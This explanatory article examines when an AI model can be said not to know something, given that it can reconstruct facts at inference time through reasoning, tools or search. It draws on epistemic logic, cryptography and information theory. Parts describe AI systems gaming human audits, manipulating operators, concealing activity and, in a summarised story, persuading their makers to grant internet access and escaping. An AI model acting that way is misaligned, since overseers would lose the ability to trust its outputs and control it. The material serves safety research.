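# Knowledge that AI models can reconstruct at inference time through reasoning, tools or search

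## What it means to say that a model does not know something

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large collection of text to continue other text. Researchers and developers put much effort into finding out what such a model knows. Sometimes they instead want to establish that it does not know something, such as how to make a dangerous pathogen or how to deceive people. An absence claim is a statement that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. Absence claims were fairly easy to interpret when models answered immediately and from their training alone. Current models may first write out pages of reasoning, search documents and run programs, and can thereby reach facts that they did not retain from training. This is called reconstruction.

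### Basic terms

The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts its training text well, and developers usually don't change them once the model is in use. A stored fact is one in the weights that the model can state in response to some prompt, without new evidence or derivation.

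Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Real Python's glossary entry *token* gives the average length of a token in English text as roughly three to four characters. A model's context window is the text it can refer to at any moment, including what it has written so far. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares this window to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training data.

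Inference means running a trained model. The network computes a probability for each possible next token, the software selects one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Each additional token requires another pass through the network, so a longer output takes more computation. The inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use on a question, measured in tokens, attempts, time or money.

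Much of the computation used at inference time now goes to chains of thought. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps that the model generates before its answer to break a complex problem into manageable parts. The steps stay in the context window, where later tokens can build on them. Early mistakes stay there too, and according to the guide, a single chain has no built-in way to recover from them. Developers now train models to produce such steps without being asked. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, accordingly treats reasoning capacity as dependent on the amount of computation used at inference time, and no longer as a fixed property of the weights.

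Two further aids bring in material from outside the network. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and copies the relevant passages into the context window. In code execution, the model writes a short program, and an ordinary computer runs it and returns the result as text. A model's toolset is all the external means available to it on a given occasion, including a scratchpad for rough work.

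### Models restricted to a domain

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a proposal called "STEM AI", in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to check that the model's computations concern nothing outside these fields. Such a model might do valuable work on, say, protein folding without any representation of human beings. Hubinger argued that it could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, because its safety would depend on its not considering humans at all. He also thought that, while working within these fields, it might create a second model that does not stay within them.

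A domain-restricted model is competent in a field such as mathematics but knows nothing about humans or itself. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without needing any knowledge of psychology, already come close. General scientific reasoning is harder to teach without knowledge of humans, because today's leading models learn it largely from text that people wrote. A developer who gave up that text would need another, probably more expensive, way to teach it.

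A separate line of argument concerns a model's knowledge of itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, an essay from 2019, recommends building a system that has no concept of "me" in its picture of the world. Such a system might learn from news stories that an AI project runs on a certain supercomputer in Mexico, and still not conclude that it is that project. The essay argues that a system with no knowledge of its own physical existence could not engage in deception or self-preservation. A commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe but doubted that anyone could build it. Predictors often do better when they account for their own effects on the world, so training for prediction may well produce self-knowledge, and the commenter saw no way to tell beforehand whether it would. The author conceded that one of the essay's three examples was wrong and called the definitions provisional.

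Less drastic proposals filter the training data of ordinary language models. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* would leave out documents about a model's own internal workings and about how researchers detect misaligned systems. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) has the broader aim of reducing chosen capabilities without harming the others. The "Scientist AI" of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) is a related proposal, but it restricts what the system can do and pursue, not which subjects it knows about.

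### Reasons for avoiding human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case for leaving human models out of AI systems in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human model" to mean a model of human preferences, or of other aspects of human thought and behaviour, that an AI system learns or imitates. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), i.e. AI of very broad ability.

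In one thought experiment, engineers use an AGI system to design the mass transit of a new city. They first test it on invented cities in a sealed environment, where it produces reasonable-looking designs and gives arguments and metrics in their favour. On this account, whether the engineers should proceed to the real city depends on whether the system models people, because they want a good design but can only check whether it looks good to them. If the system has knowledge of transport but not of the people judging its work, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. If it also has knowledge of what those people approve of, the design may look good because of that knowledge instead.

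Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 designs are good. When the system knows only about transport, the engineers approve 18 of the 20 good designs and 8 of the 80 bad ones, so the probability that an approved design is good is 18/(18 + 8), or about 69%. If the system also knows what the engineers like, and they approve all 20 good designs and 72 of the bad ones, the audit becomes less informative. The share of good designs is the same, but the probability that an approved design is good falls to 20/(20 + 72), or about 22%.

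Kumar and Garrabrant state the point in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this with a student who prepares from past test papers instead of the material. The higher the student's score, the less it has to reflect knowledge of the subject. Leaving out human models does not fully remove the problem, because engineers who reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again are selecting, over many rounds, for designs that get past them. But this selection acts between versions of the system, not while it runs, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect its effect to be weaker.

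Complete independence is probably impossible, because a transit design that passes the audit must reflect some of what passengers want, such as short waits, and that is already information about people. The argument is better read as a case for limiting such information than for eliminating it.

Manipulation is the other reason that bears most directly on domain restriction. A faulty system might conceal its activity, break into a supposedly secure computer, or influence its operators. A good psychological model makes all of this easier because the system can use it to infer what mistakes people make and how they will respond. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A small error in building a system that models people could therefore have much worse results than the same error in a system that does not.

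Their remaining reasons depend on more particular assumptions:

- A programming error might leave a system maximising the wrong quantity. It seems better for that quantity to concern puzzles than human preferences, above all if the error has reversed its sign.
- A system that accurately represents and cares about human values gives hostile parties something to threaten.
- A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such entities "mind crime".
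- Humans pursue goals, so a system that predicts them well may come to contain parts that pursue goals as well. Kumar and Garrabrant think that human modelling adds only a little to this risk.

They do not present these arguments as decisive, and they list several difficulties. It is hard to specify a useful task without referring to what people want, and even an abstract task reveals a little about whoever set it. Some work may need human-like thinking to be done well. Supervising how a system reasons, and not only its results, also teaches it something about the people giving feedback, so a developer may have to trade one safeguard against another.

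The audit and manipulation arguments both concern the knowledge a system can use while it is working. A lack of psychology in the weights at the end of training does little for the transit engineers if the system then uses a week of computing to work out what they find persuasive before it submits its design.

### An invented example: how many fingers?

Suppose a company trains a model only on arithmetic and engineering tables. An employee asks it, in a notation it can handle, how many fingers its makers have. The question itself implies that the model has makers and that they have fingers. The model could produce the correct answer, ten, by recall, derivation or lookup.

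Recall means producing a stored fact. Perhaps the company overlooked a table on control panel design that lists the operator's number of fingers as 10, and training stored that entry in the weights. The model may output the entry immediately, or it may need to write out the neighbouring rows first. Both are recall, because writing out the rows only helps the model retrieve an entry it has already stored.

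Derivation means reaching a fact that is not stored, by reasoning or computing from other facts or from the input. Suppose that the company did remove the table on control panels. All the other tables write numbers in base ten, with ten digits and a carry into the next column after 9. Arithmetic does not require this, since any whole number above one can serve as a base. Two suits electronic circuits, and twelve divides evenly by 2, 3, 4 and 6, while ten divides only by 2 and 5. The preference for ten therefore probably has a cause outside arithmetic, and one possible cause is that the makers learned to count on their fingers. The model could reasonably answer "ten", but not with certainty, because people with ten fingers have also counted in twenties and in sixties. The same reasoning applied to a Babylonian table, which uses base sixty, would lead to the wrong conclusion that its makers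 had sixty fingers.

When a model looks up a fact, the fact comes from outside its weights. If the model is allowed to open files on the computer where it runs, and one of them is a first-aid manual, it may find the answer to a first-aid question there. Its weights then don't need to contain anything about the human body, only the ability to find and use the manual.

A model can combine these routes. If an order form for protective gloves lists five finger sleeves per glove and two gloves per worker, the model can look up both numbers and multiply them to find the number of sleeves per worker. Reconstruction covers derivation, lookup and any mix of the two, but not recall. Tool use alone doesn't show which route the model took, because a program can open a file or carry out a calculation.

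A model's answer alone also doesn't show whether it knows something. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, gives an example from real models in the talk *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*. Smaller language models had memorised particular sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 and could not carry a ten, while larger ones appear to follow something closer to a procedure, yet both answer 4 when given 2 + 2. Cotra expects a model's knowledge of its own situation to develop in a similar way, with no sharp starting point.

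### What a wrong quick answer leaves open

Now suppose the employee permits one token of output and no tools, and the model answers "8". This wrong answer is not enough to conclude that the model does not know how many fingers people have. The number may be stored but not come out in response to this prompt, since a stored fact requires only that some prompt can draw it out. The model may be able to derive the number from base ten but have had no room to write the steps. The manual may be on the disk, but the model had no permission to open it. The error may also be an accident of sampling, since the software often selects each token partly at random and a second attempt could give "10".

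A correct quick answer would also be weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because ten is a common number in engineering tables and the model might have produced it for almost any question about quantity.

To learn more, the employee has to change the conditions, preferably one at a time. Changing the prompt tests for recall, and giving the model access to files tests for lookup. A larger inference budget mainly tests for derivation, at least if *Beyond the Black Box* is right that chains of thought help mostly with mathematical and symbolic tasks and add very little to the retrieval of general knowledge. If the model still fails, either nothing in the weights or the inputs determines the answer (an informational absence), or they do determine it but working it out takes more computation than the budget allowed (a computational absence). More computation can end a computational absence,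 but an informational absence ends only when new information arrives, for instance in a file.

The company may still want to assure others that its model knows nothing about human bodies. Must that claim state the inference budget and tools it assumes, as an indexed absence claim does? And how long does it hold, given that someone may later run the same weights for longer or connect them to a search engine?

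## Theories in which knowledge depends on the ability to compute

Philosophers and computer scientists were asking a version of the employee's question long before language models existed. A person who knows the rules of arithmetic has, in a sense, everything needed to find the prime factors of 1,022,117 (the prime numbers that multiply to give it), but few such people could name them on sight. Logic, cryptography and information theory all have formal definitions that bear on whether such a person knows the factors, and researchers in all three fields eventually added a limit on computation.

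### Logical omniscience

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. Its standard definition of knowledge goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) and uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with the person's information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a yard but not see it. The hen in the yard always clucks, and a dog there would never bark. All the worlds compatible with what Zoe hears contain a hen, but only some contain a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

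This definition works less well for arithmetic. The factors of 1,022,117 are 1009 and 1013 in every possible world, and therefore in every world compatible with a person's information. By the definition, everyone knows this, including children who cannot yet multiply. More generally, anything that follows from what a person knows is also true in all the worlds their information allows, so they count as knowing it too. This is called the problem of logical omniscience.

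Hintikka was aware that people often fail to see what follows from what they know. He first suggested calling the denial of such a consequence "indefensible" rather than inconsistent. Critics replied that this finds fault with the statement, when the shortcoming is in the person's ability to reason. In 1975 he turned to "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions that a person with limited resources has not noticed. Someone who has not factored 1,022,117 may then take seriously a world in which it is prime. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago, 2006) argues that both responses fail. Both also lack a measure of work, so an impossible world can represent a contradiction that someone has missed, but not how much thought it would take to find it.

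### Implicit belief and algorithmic knowledge

In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque distinguished implicit from explicit belief. An agent implicitly believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Logical omniscience is harmless here, because implicit belief concerns what the beliefs imply, not what the agent can say. Explicit belief is what the agent actually holds, and it needs a weaker logic. Levesque based this logic on situations, in which a statement can be undecided or even both true and false. An agent explicitly believes whatever is true in every situation it considers. It may therefore explicitly believe "the valve is shut" and "either the valve is not shut or the pump is off" without explicitly believing "the pump is off", since the valve may be both shut and not shut in one of those situations.

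For statements in a certain standard form, a computer can quickly decide whether explicit belief in one brings explicit belief in another. The conclusions are always logically correct, but the method misses some valid ones. It also sets the same standard of reasoning for every agent. In 1994 Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, made the agent's own procedure part of the definition instead. They describe an agent's state as a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the algorithm the agent uses and ℓ is its data. Given a statement φ and the data, the algorithm returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent has algorithmic knowledge of φ exactly when

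A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

"No" means the agent does not know φ to be true, not that φ is false. "?" means the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ. Halpern and colleagues also keep the possible-worlds definition for implicit knowledge.

So far, the algorithm may return "Yes" whether or not the agent implicitly knows the statement, in which case the agent has only a belief. An algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" only where the agent implicitly knows the statement and "No" only where it does not. Soundness rules out wrong answers but does not make an algorithm useful, since an algorithm that always returns "?" is also sound.

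The algorithm has to belong to the agent's state because the existence of a correct algorithm shows very little. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "Yes" or one that always prints "No" gives the right answer, so the agent must also have some way of choosing the right program. Similarly, someone can get a language model to state almost any fact by putting it in the prompt, so a prompt can show that a fact is stored only if it does not supply that fact.

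Halpern and colleagues illustrate the definition with two people who receive the same encrypted message, only one of whom has the secret key. The encrypted text determines the original text, so both people implicitly know what the message says, but only the person with the key has algorithmic knowledge of it. The key could count as data or as part of the decryption algorithm, and they leave this choice to whoever applies the framework. The distinction between data and algorithm is even less clear in a neural network, because the same weights hold both facts and procedures.

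Their framework also requires the algorithm to finish within one "round", a unit of activity whose length depends on the application. For a language model, the length of a round sets the inference budget. The model has algorithmic knowledge of much more if a round is an hour of reasoning with a search engine than if it is the time taken to produce one token.

### Messages that convey no knowledge

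Cryptographers reached the same issue by asking what a person gains from a message. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, treat knowledge as relative to a model of computation with specified resources. By their convention, a message conveys no knowledge if the receiver could have simulated it in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A hundred random bits carry a hundred bits of information in the usual sense but no knowledge, because the receiver could produce random bits by tossing coins. Likewise, a reporter gains no knowledge by calling a police officer if the reporter could have written the same conversation without the call.

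The convention makes it possible to prove something without revealing why it is true. One protocol in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) concerns squares modulo a number N. A number y is a square modulo N if the square of some whole number leaves the same remainder as y when divided by N. For instance, 2 is a square modulo 7 because 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves remainder 2. When N is large and its factors are secret, no quick general method is known for deciding whether y is a square. A prover who has a square root of y could convince a verifier by revealing it, but the verifier would then learn the root as well as the fact that y is a square.

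Instead, the prover sends a random square u. The verifier tosses a coin and, depending on the result, asks for a square root of u or of u × y. If y is not a square, u and u × y cannot both have square roots, so a dishonest prover fails each round at least half the time. The chance of passing 20 rounds is below one in a million.

The verifier is now convinced, but could have written the whole exchange alone. It could decide the coin toss first, choose a root w, and then compute the matching u, which is w² in one case and w² divided by y (modulo N) in the other. The real exchange is convincing only because the prover had to send u before learning the result of the toss. A proof is zero-knowledge if this kind of simulation is possible for every polynomial-time verifier, including one that breaks the rules to try to extract a secret. The simulated exchange may differ from the real one, as long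 as no polynomial-time test can tell them apart.

The convention applies to facts about an object that both sides already have, such as N and y. Goldwasser and colleagues contrast this with a coin toss that only some people witnessed. Someone who missed the toss could easily write down "heads" but would have no reason to believe it, so they learn something from a truthful report of the result. The same difference matters when developers filter training data. Removing a table of square numbers withholds very little from a model that can multiply, but removing a table of survey results about people may withhold a lot, even if the model could produce tables that look just like it.

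### Usable information

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures in bits how much one quantity X reveals about another quantity Y. It assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. By this measure, intercepted messages in code reveal the enemy's plans even if nobody can read them. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with one who may use only certain methods of prediction. These methods form a "predictive family", V. Each method f takes an input x and assigns a probability, f[x](y), to every possible answer y. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is

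H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)].

Here −log f[x](y) is a penalty that grows as the method gives the true answer a lower probability, E is the average over cases, and "inf" picks out the lowest average penalty that methods in the family can reach or approach. The V-information from X to Y is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing X rather than nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

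If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information.

For example, suppose someone multiplies pairs of very large random primes, each equally likely to end in 3 or 7. X is the product and Y is the last digit of the smaller prime. Without X, an observer can only guess Y, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An observer with unlimited computing power can factor X and learn Y, so the Shannon information is 1 bit. If V contains only quick methods that cannot do better than guessing, the V-information is 0. If a program t factors X and writes out the primes, any observer who can read the smaller prime's last digit gets the full bit from t(X). Intermediate values are also possible. A method that assigns 80% probability to one digit and is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it extracts about 0.28 bits.

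The data processing inequality, a theorem stating that I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), appears to rule out such a gain. It means that no processing of X can increase its mutual information with Y. Xu and colleagues write that V-information violates the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says it does not, because the processing only makes existing information more usable. They disagree mostly about wording. The theorem applies to observers with unlimited computing power, who gain nothing from t because they can do the factoring themselves. An observer with limited computing power does gain, because the factoring was done with computation that doesn't count toward that limit.

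In a language model, a chain of thought can serve as t, since it puts intermediate results into the context window for later tokens to use. One predictive family might then contain the answers a model can give in one token, and a larger family all those it can give in up to 10,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family never increases the remaining uncertainty, so failure with the small family is no evidence of failure with the large one. However, the theorem concerns the best method in each family, and a particular model may still reason its way from a correct answer to a wrong one.

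An input can also make a single prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of V-information for individual cases. Its value is negative when a model would predict better without the input. The Babylonian table would be an example if it led a model to replace a good guess with the answer that people have sixty fingers.

The computation done in training can also make information usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone. The rules are short, but the trained network is large and plays better than any person. Good play already followed from the rules, but it took a great deal of computation to put it into the weights. In the same way, a domain-restricted model could come to store facts that appear nowhere in its training data.

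### Knowing and cost

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that everyday talk of knowledge already depends on how much computation is needed. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. Someone could try to beat the record with "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". That phrase describes exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and a program could eventually print it. Yet no mathematician would call it a known prime. Aaronson attributes this to the fact that there is a fast method for writing out the digits of the record prime, but no method known to be similarly fast for the next one.

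Aaronson also discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can soon say yes when asked whether 43 × 37 = 1591, but may have no answer when asked for the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests that knowing often means having a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time. People have a fast method for multiplication but not for factoring, so being able to answer only the first question is not a contradiction.

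Aaronson raises objections to his own proposal. One is that the same question belongs to many families of questions, which can differ in difficulty. "Is 432,150 composite?" (not prime) is hard as a question about large numbers in general but easy as a question about numbers ending in 0, and a person has to notice the 0. Another is that computational complexity theory, which describes how work grows as problems get larger, can explain why nobody plays perfect chess on boards of every size, but not why nobody does so on the ordinary 8 × 8 board. Perfect play on that board takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰, and any fixed number counts as efficient in this theory, however large it is. Aaronson concludes that the theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

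The chess objection matters less for a particular language model, because its computation is limited to a specific number of tokens or hours. The objection about families remains. A model may have a method that would answer a question but not recognise that the method applies, so the computation needed to answer can depend on how the question is worded.

### A number and some coin tosses

The simplest way to factor 1,022,117 is to divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2. The search can stop at the square root, about 1011, because any factor above the root has a partner below it. There are 169 primes up to that point, and the last of them, 1009, is the first that divides the number exactly. If a language model needs 30 tokens for each division, it needs about 5,000 tokens in total. It could therefore find the factors this way with a limit of 10,000 tokens, but not with a limit of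 1,000. A model that can run code could find them with a short program.

There is also a shortcut for factoring 1,022,117. It is 4 less than 1,022,121, the square of 1011, so it equals 1011² − 2² = (1011 − 2) × (1011 + 2) = 1009 × 1013. The 169 divisions are the work required by one method, and another method may require much less. This shortcut works only because the two factors are so close together, but nobody has proved that there is no fast method for large numbers in general. Claims that an answer takes too much computation usually rest on the best method anyone knows, which is why cryptographers attach dates to the key lengths they recommend.

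Now suppose that someone tosses a coin 20 times and pockets it each time without looking. A computer can quickly list all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of heads and tails, but nothing will distinguish the true one from the others. A reader who tries 1009 as a factor can confirm it by division, but has no way to check a guess at the coin tosses, even with more computation.

The factors are a computational absence for a reader who has only the number and the rules of arithmetic. This information determines the factors, but finding them takes more work than the budget allows. In Halpern and colleagues' terms, the reader has implicit knowledge of the factors but not algorithmic knowledge. The coin tosses are an informational absence because many sequences fit everything the reader has. The reader therefore lacks even implicit knowledge of them, and the V-information is zero for every family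 of methods.

It can be hard to tell from a model's failures which kind of absence is responsible. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If the generator is strong, Finzi and colleagues explain, no polynomial-time observer without the seed can distinguish its output from true randomness. Yet once the sequence is much longer than the seed, an observer with unlimited computing power could almost always work out the seed and predict the rest. Cryptographers rely on such generators, though nobody has proved that they exist. Someone who claims an informational absence therefore needs evidence beyond failed attempts, including how the fact came about and what the weights and inputs contain.

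The information a model has can narrow down many facts about people without settling them. For example, tables of numbers in base ten suggest that the people who wrote them probably have ten fingers, but don't rule out other numbers. The possible-worlds definition counts this as no knowledge, while V-information gives it a value between zero and certainty. The weights and inputs limit how well any method could predict the answer, and only new information can raise that limit. The inference budget affects how close the model gets to it.

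### Are all derivable facts already known?

If there is no limit on computation, calling every derivable fact "known" makes the word useless. Aaronson describes how to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols by checking all 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols. At n = 1000, this search would take longer than the stars will last. If that time is ignored, a model that had the axioms of arithmetic would "know" every theorem that follows from them, and so would any student who had read the axioms. It would never be true to say that either of them did not know a provable theorem.

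Restricting knowledge to what a person has already thought of would instead exclude too much. Hardly anyone has considered whether 83,190 is composite, but most people who know what "composite" means can say immediately that it is. It would be odd to say that they had not known this until someone asked.

Stating how much computation is allowed avoids both problems. "Derivable within 200 tokens, without tools" includes the fact that 83,190 is composite and, as far as anyone knows, excludes the factors of a 600-digit product of two random primes. A limit of a million tokens includes more, but any finite limit excludes something, so the description remains informative. Nobody has to decide exactly how much computation still counts as knowing.

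The right budget depends on the purpose of the claim. If the transit engineers' system computes for a week before it submits its design, they need to know what it can derive in a week, and they can't learn that from a test that allows one token of output.

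## Thought experiments about inferring humans from very little data

Some writers on AI risk think that far more can be inferred from a small amount of data than people expect. If they are right, leaving psychology out of a training set may achieve little, because a sufficiently capable model could work out human psychology from other material. They argue mostly through thought experiments about reasoners far more capable than any human.

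### A message from the stars

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, published the short story *That Alien Message*. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people with Einstein's ability are fairly common. One night, stars around the galaxy begin to change brightness, one per second. Some become exactly 256 times brighter and others 256 times dimmer, so astronomers see a string of binary digits. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when they have received 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte.

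The characters notice that neighbouring groups of 32 bits are very similar and that the sequence roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, so they arrange it in rows of 512 groups. The result looks like a picture with four colour values at each point, but it varies more in one direction than the other, unlike an ordinary flat picture. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it represents a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. To check for theories that only fit data already seen, teachers sometimes show new students just the first 32 rows and test the students' models on the other 224.

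Ten years later a second grid arrives, showing the same objects slightly moved, which fits the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automaton theories. The third grid shows how the motion changes, and the fifth almost exactly matches the physicists' prediction. Millennia later, the frames show creatures with tentacles trying to teach the viewers a sign for "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation run by these aliens, who are not very intelligent. They work out the aliens' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and have tiny machines built in the aliens' world. The aliens suspect nothing, because half a billion years for the humans is only three days for them. The humans represent an AI system, and the aliens represent its makers.

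Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's theory. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. He accepts that an extra bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that it provides no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Even within these limits, 30 ideally informative bits could single out one hypothesis among a billion.

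Readers of the story pointed out that its characters start with thousands of years of science and a whole world of their own to compare with the one in the grids. They also get much more data before they attempt any psychology. If a grid arrives every ten years, they have 200 grids after two thousand years, or about 105 megabytes, and by then the grids show the aliens themselves. The first half megabyte gives the characters only some geometry. The story is therefore better support for the claim that a long time to think gets much more out of the same data than for the claim that a little data is enough to infer a psychology.

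### Three frames of a falling apple

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim about the apple. Titotal took it to mean that the superintelligence must have reason to think the theory is likely, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce the equations by accident.

The analysis makes two large concessions at the start, that the system can somehow tell its data are images and that the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, markings near its middle move further than those near its edges, while some disappear on one side and others appear on the opposite side. From this, the system could infer a solid three-dimensional object. Three frames give two speeds, and so a first estimate of acceleration. After that, each frame adds less. Frame 21, for example, contains little that could not be predicted from the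 first 20.

But an observer can't tell from the acceleration alone what causes it. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. The attraction might depend on an unseen property similar to electric charge. Objects might simply accelerate unless something stops them.

The gravitational attraction between two falling apples is too weak to see in a video. The apples fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which even seems to count against Newton's claim that masses attract. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons (from F = Gm₁m₂/r²), which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on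 an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

To explain the fall with Newton's theory of gravity, the system would have to assume a body outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it and whose centre is millions of times further away than anything in view. Even then, the frames would not show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about one part in three million over a fall of one metre.

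Bayes' theorem shows why the simpler theory wins. For two theories A and B and data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

The first ratio on the right compares how well the theories predict the data, and the second compares how probable they were beforehand. Let A be "objects accelerate downwards at a constant rate" and B be Newton's theory plus an unseen planet. If both predict the frames equally well, the first ratio is 1 and the frames leave the odds unchanged. A reasoner who gives simpler theories a higher starting probability, as Ockham's razor recommends, will still prefer A.

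General relativity is even more complicated than Newton's theory, and its advantage appears only in observations very different from webcam video of an apple, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century. The video would not show that drift, though a model trained only on text from before 1915 could have learned about it.

Both of titotal's sample pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, were computer-generated, and the software that made them contained neither theory of gravity. A system that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from. A later essay, *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, agrees that three frames fit an essentially infinite number of possible universes, and suggests that titotal may still overstate how much the frames narrow the possibilities.

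More computing power does not overcome this argument about information, because no amount of reasoning can distinguish two theories that predict the same frames. Yudkowsky's wording also allows a weaker reading, in which general relativity only has to be somewhere on the list of hypotheses. But a reasoner able to list every computable theory would have it on the list before seeing any frames, so its presence there would not show what can be learned from three of them.

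### Induction with unlimited computing power

Some readers objected that titotal had imagined the superintelligence as a clever human physicist. They thought a better guide was Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. The method discards programs whose output does not match the data and predicts with the rest. No real computer can carry it out in full. One reader guessed that general relativity would take less than a kilobyte to write as a program, whereas a few images supply megabytes of data, apparently far more than a reasoner using this method would need.

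Another reader replied that a program containing only the laws of physics does not output a picture of an apple. It must also specify a camera taking a photo on a planet of roughly the Earth's size, where apples exist. These extra parts, which connect the laws to what the reasoner sees, are known as bridge rules. They are much longer than the laws, and Solomonoff induction penalises every bit equally. It might therefore favour a program with more complicated laws than Newton's but shorter bridge rules.

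Suppose the full Newtonian program, including planet and camera, is 1,000 bits longer than one that just moves a red shape down the screen. It then starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less weight, and can make up the difference only by accounting for at least 1,000 bits of detail that the shorter program would have to list separately, such as the exact positions of shadows and reflections. Long and varied footage probably contains enough such detail, but three frames may not. The first reader answered that the bridge rules might fit into about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video could be enough. Neither side had a measurement to settle this. File size is a poor guide because a 400-megapixel photo taken in a dark room with the lens cap on reveals hardly anything, as titotal remarks.

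A different reply started from the fact that somebody made the picture. Even a computer-generated picture of an apple comes from a universe with beings who build computers and have some reason to show an AI an apple, so a reasoner could give more weight to laws of physics that allow such beings to exist. This also matters for a domain-restricted model, because people produce its data.

Using this evidence would require a vast computation to work out which laws of physics lead to intelligent life. One participant doubted that a realistic reasoner could infer even quantum physics, because ordinary computers cannot accurately simulate most quantum systems in a reasonable time. Solomonoff induction helps us study what the data determine, but it does not show how much of this a model could find in a million tokens, or a trillion.

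### From falling objects to psychology

Working out the laws of gravity would not teach a system how to manipulate people. Soon after the story appeared, a reader objected that many alien species would be about as likely as humans to produce a video of a falling rock. The reader's objection was that the bits in the video are not correlated with the psychology of whoever filmed it, not that there are too few of them. If two species with very different minds are equally likely to make the same video, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem is 1, and the video does not help to tell them apart.

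Another reader thought the video would reveal a lot. For example, a camera that records red, green and blue suggests that its makers' eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. The reader who had raised the objection agreed that such clues narrow the possibilities somewhat, but argued that they leave the choice of a manipulation strategy almost completely open. Oxygen-breathing creatures with three-colour vision, on a planet of known size, could have many kinds of mind, unless evolution strongly tends to produce similar minds wherever it produces technology.

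Nobody knows how strong that tendency is. If it is weak, the makers' psychology is an informational absence for a system that has only the rock video, and a week of computing would not reveal what the transit engineers find persuasive. If it is strong, the system could infer more about the makers from the video and the existence of a camera than it might seem. The absence would then be computational, because the system would have to work out the likely course of evolution.

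### What tasks and theorems reveal

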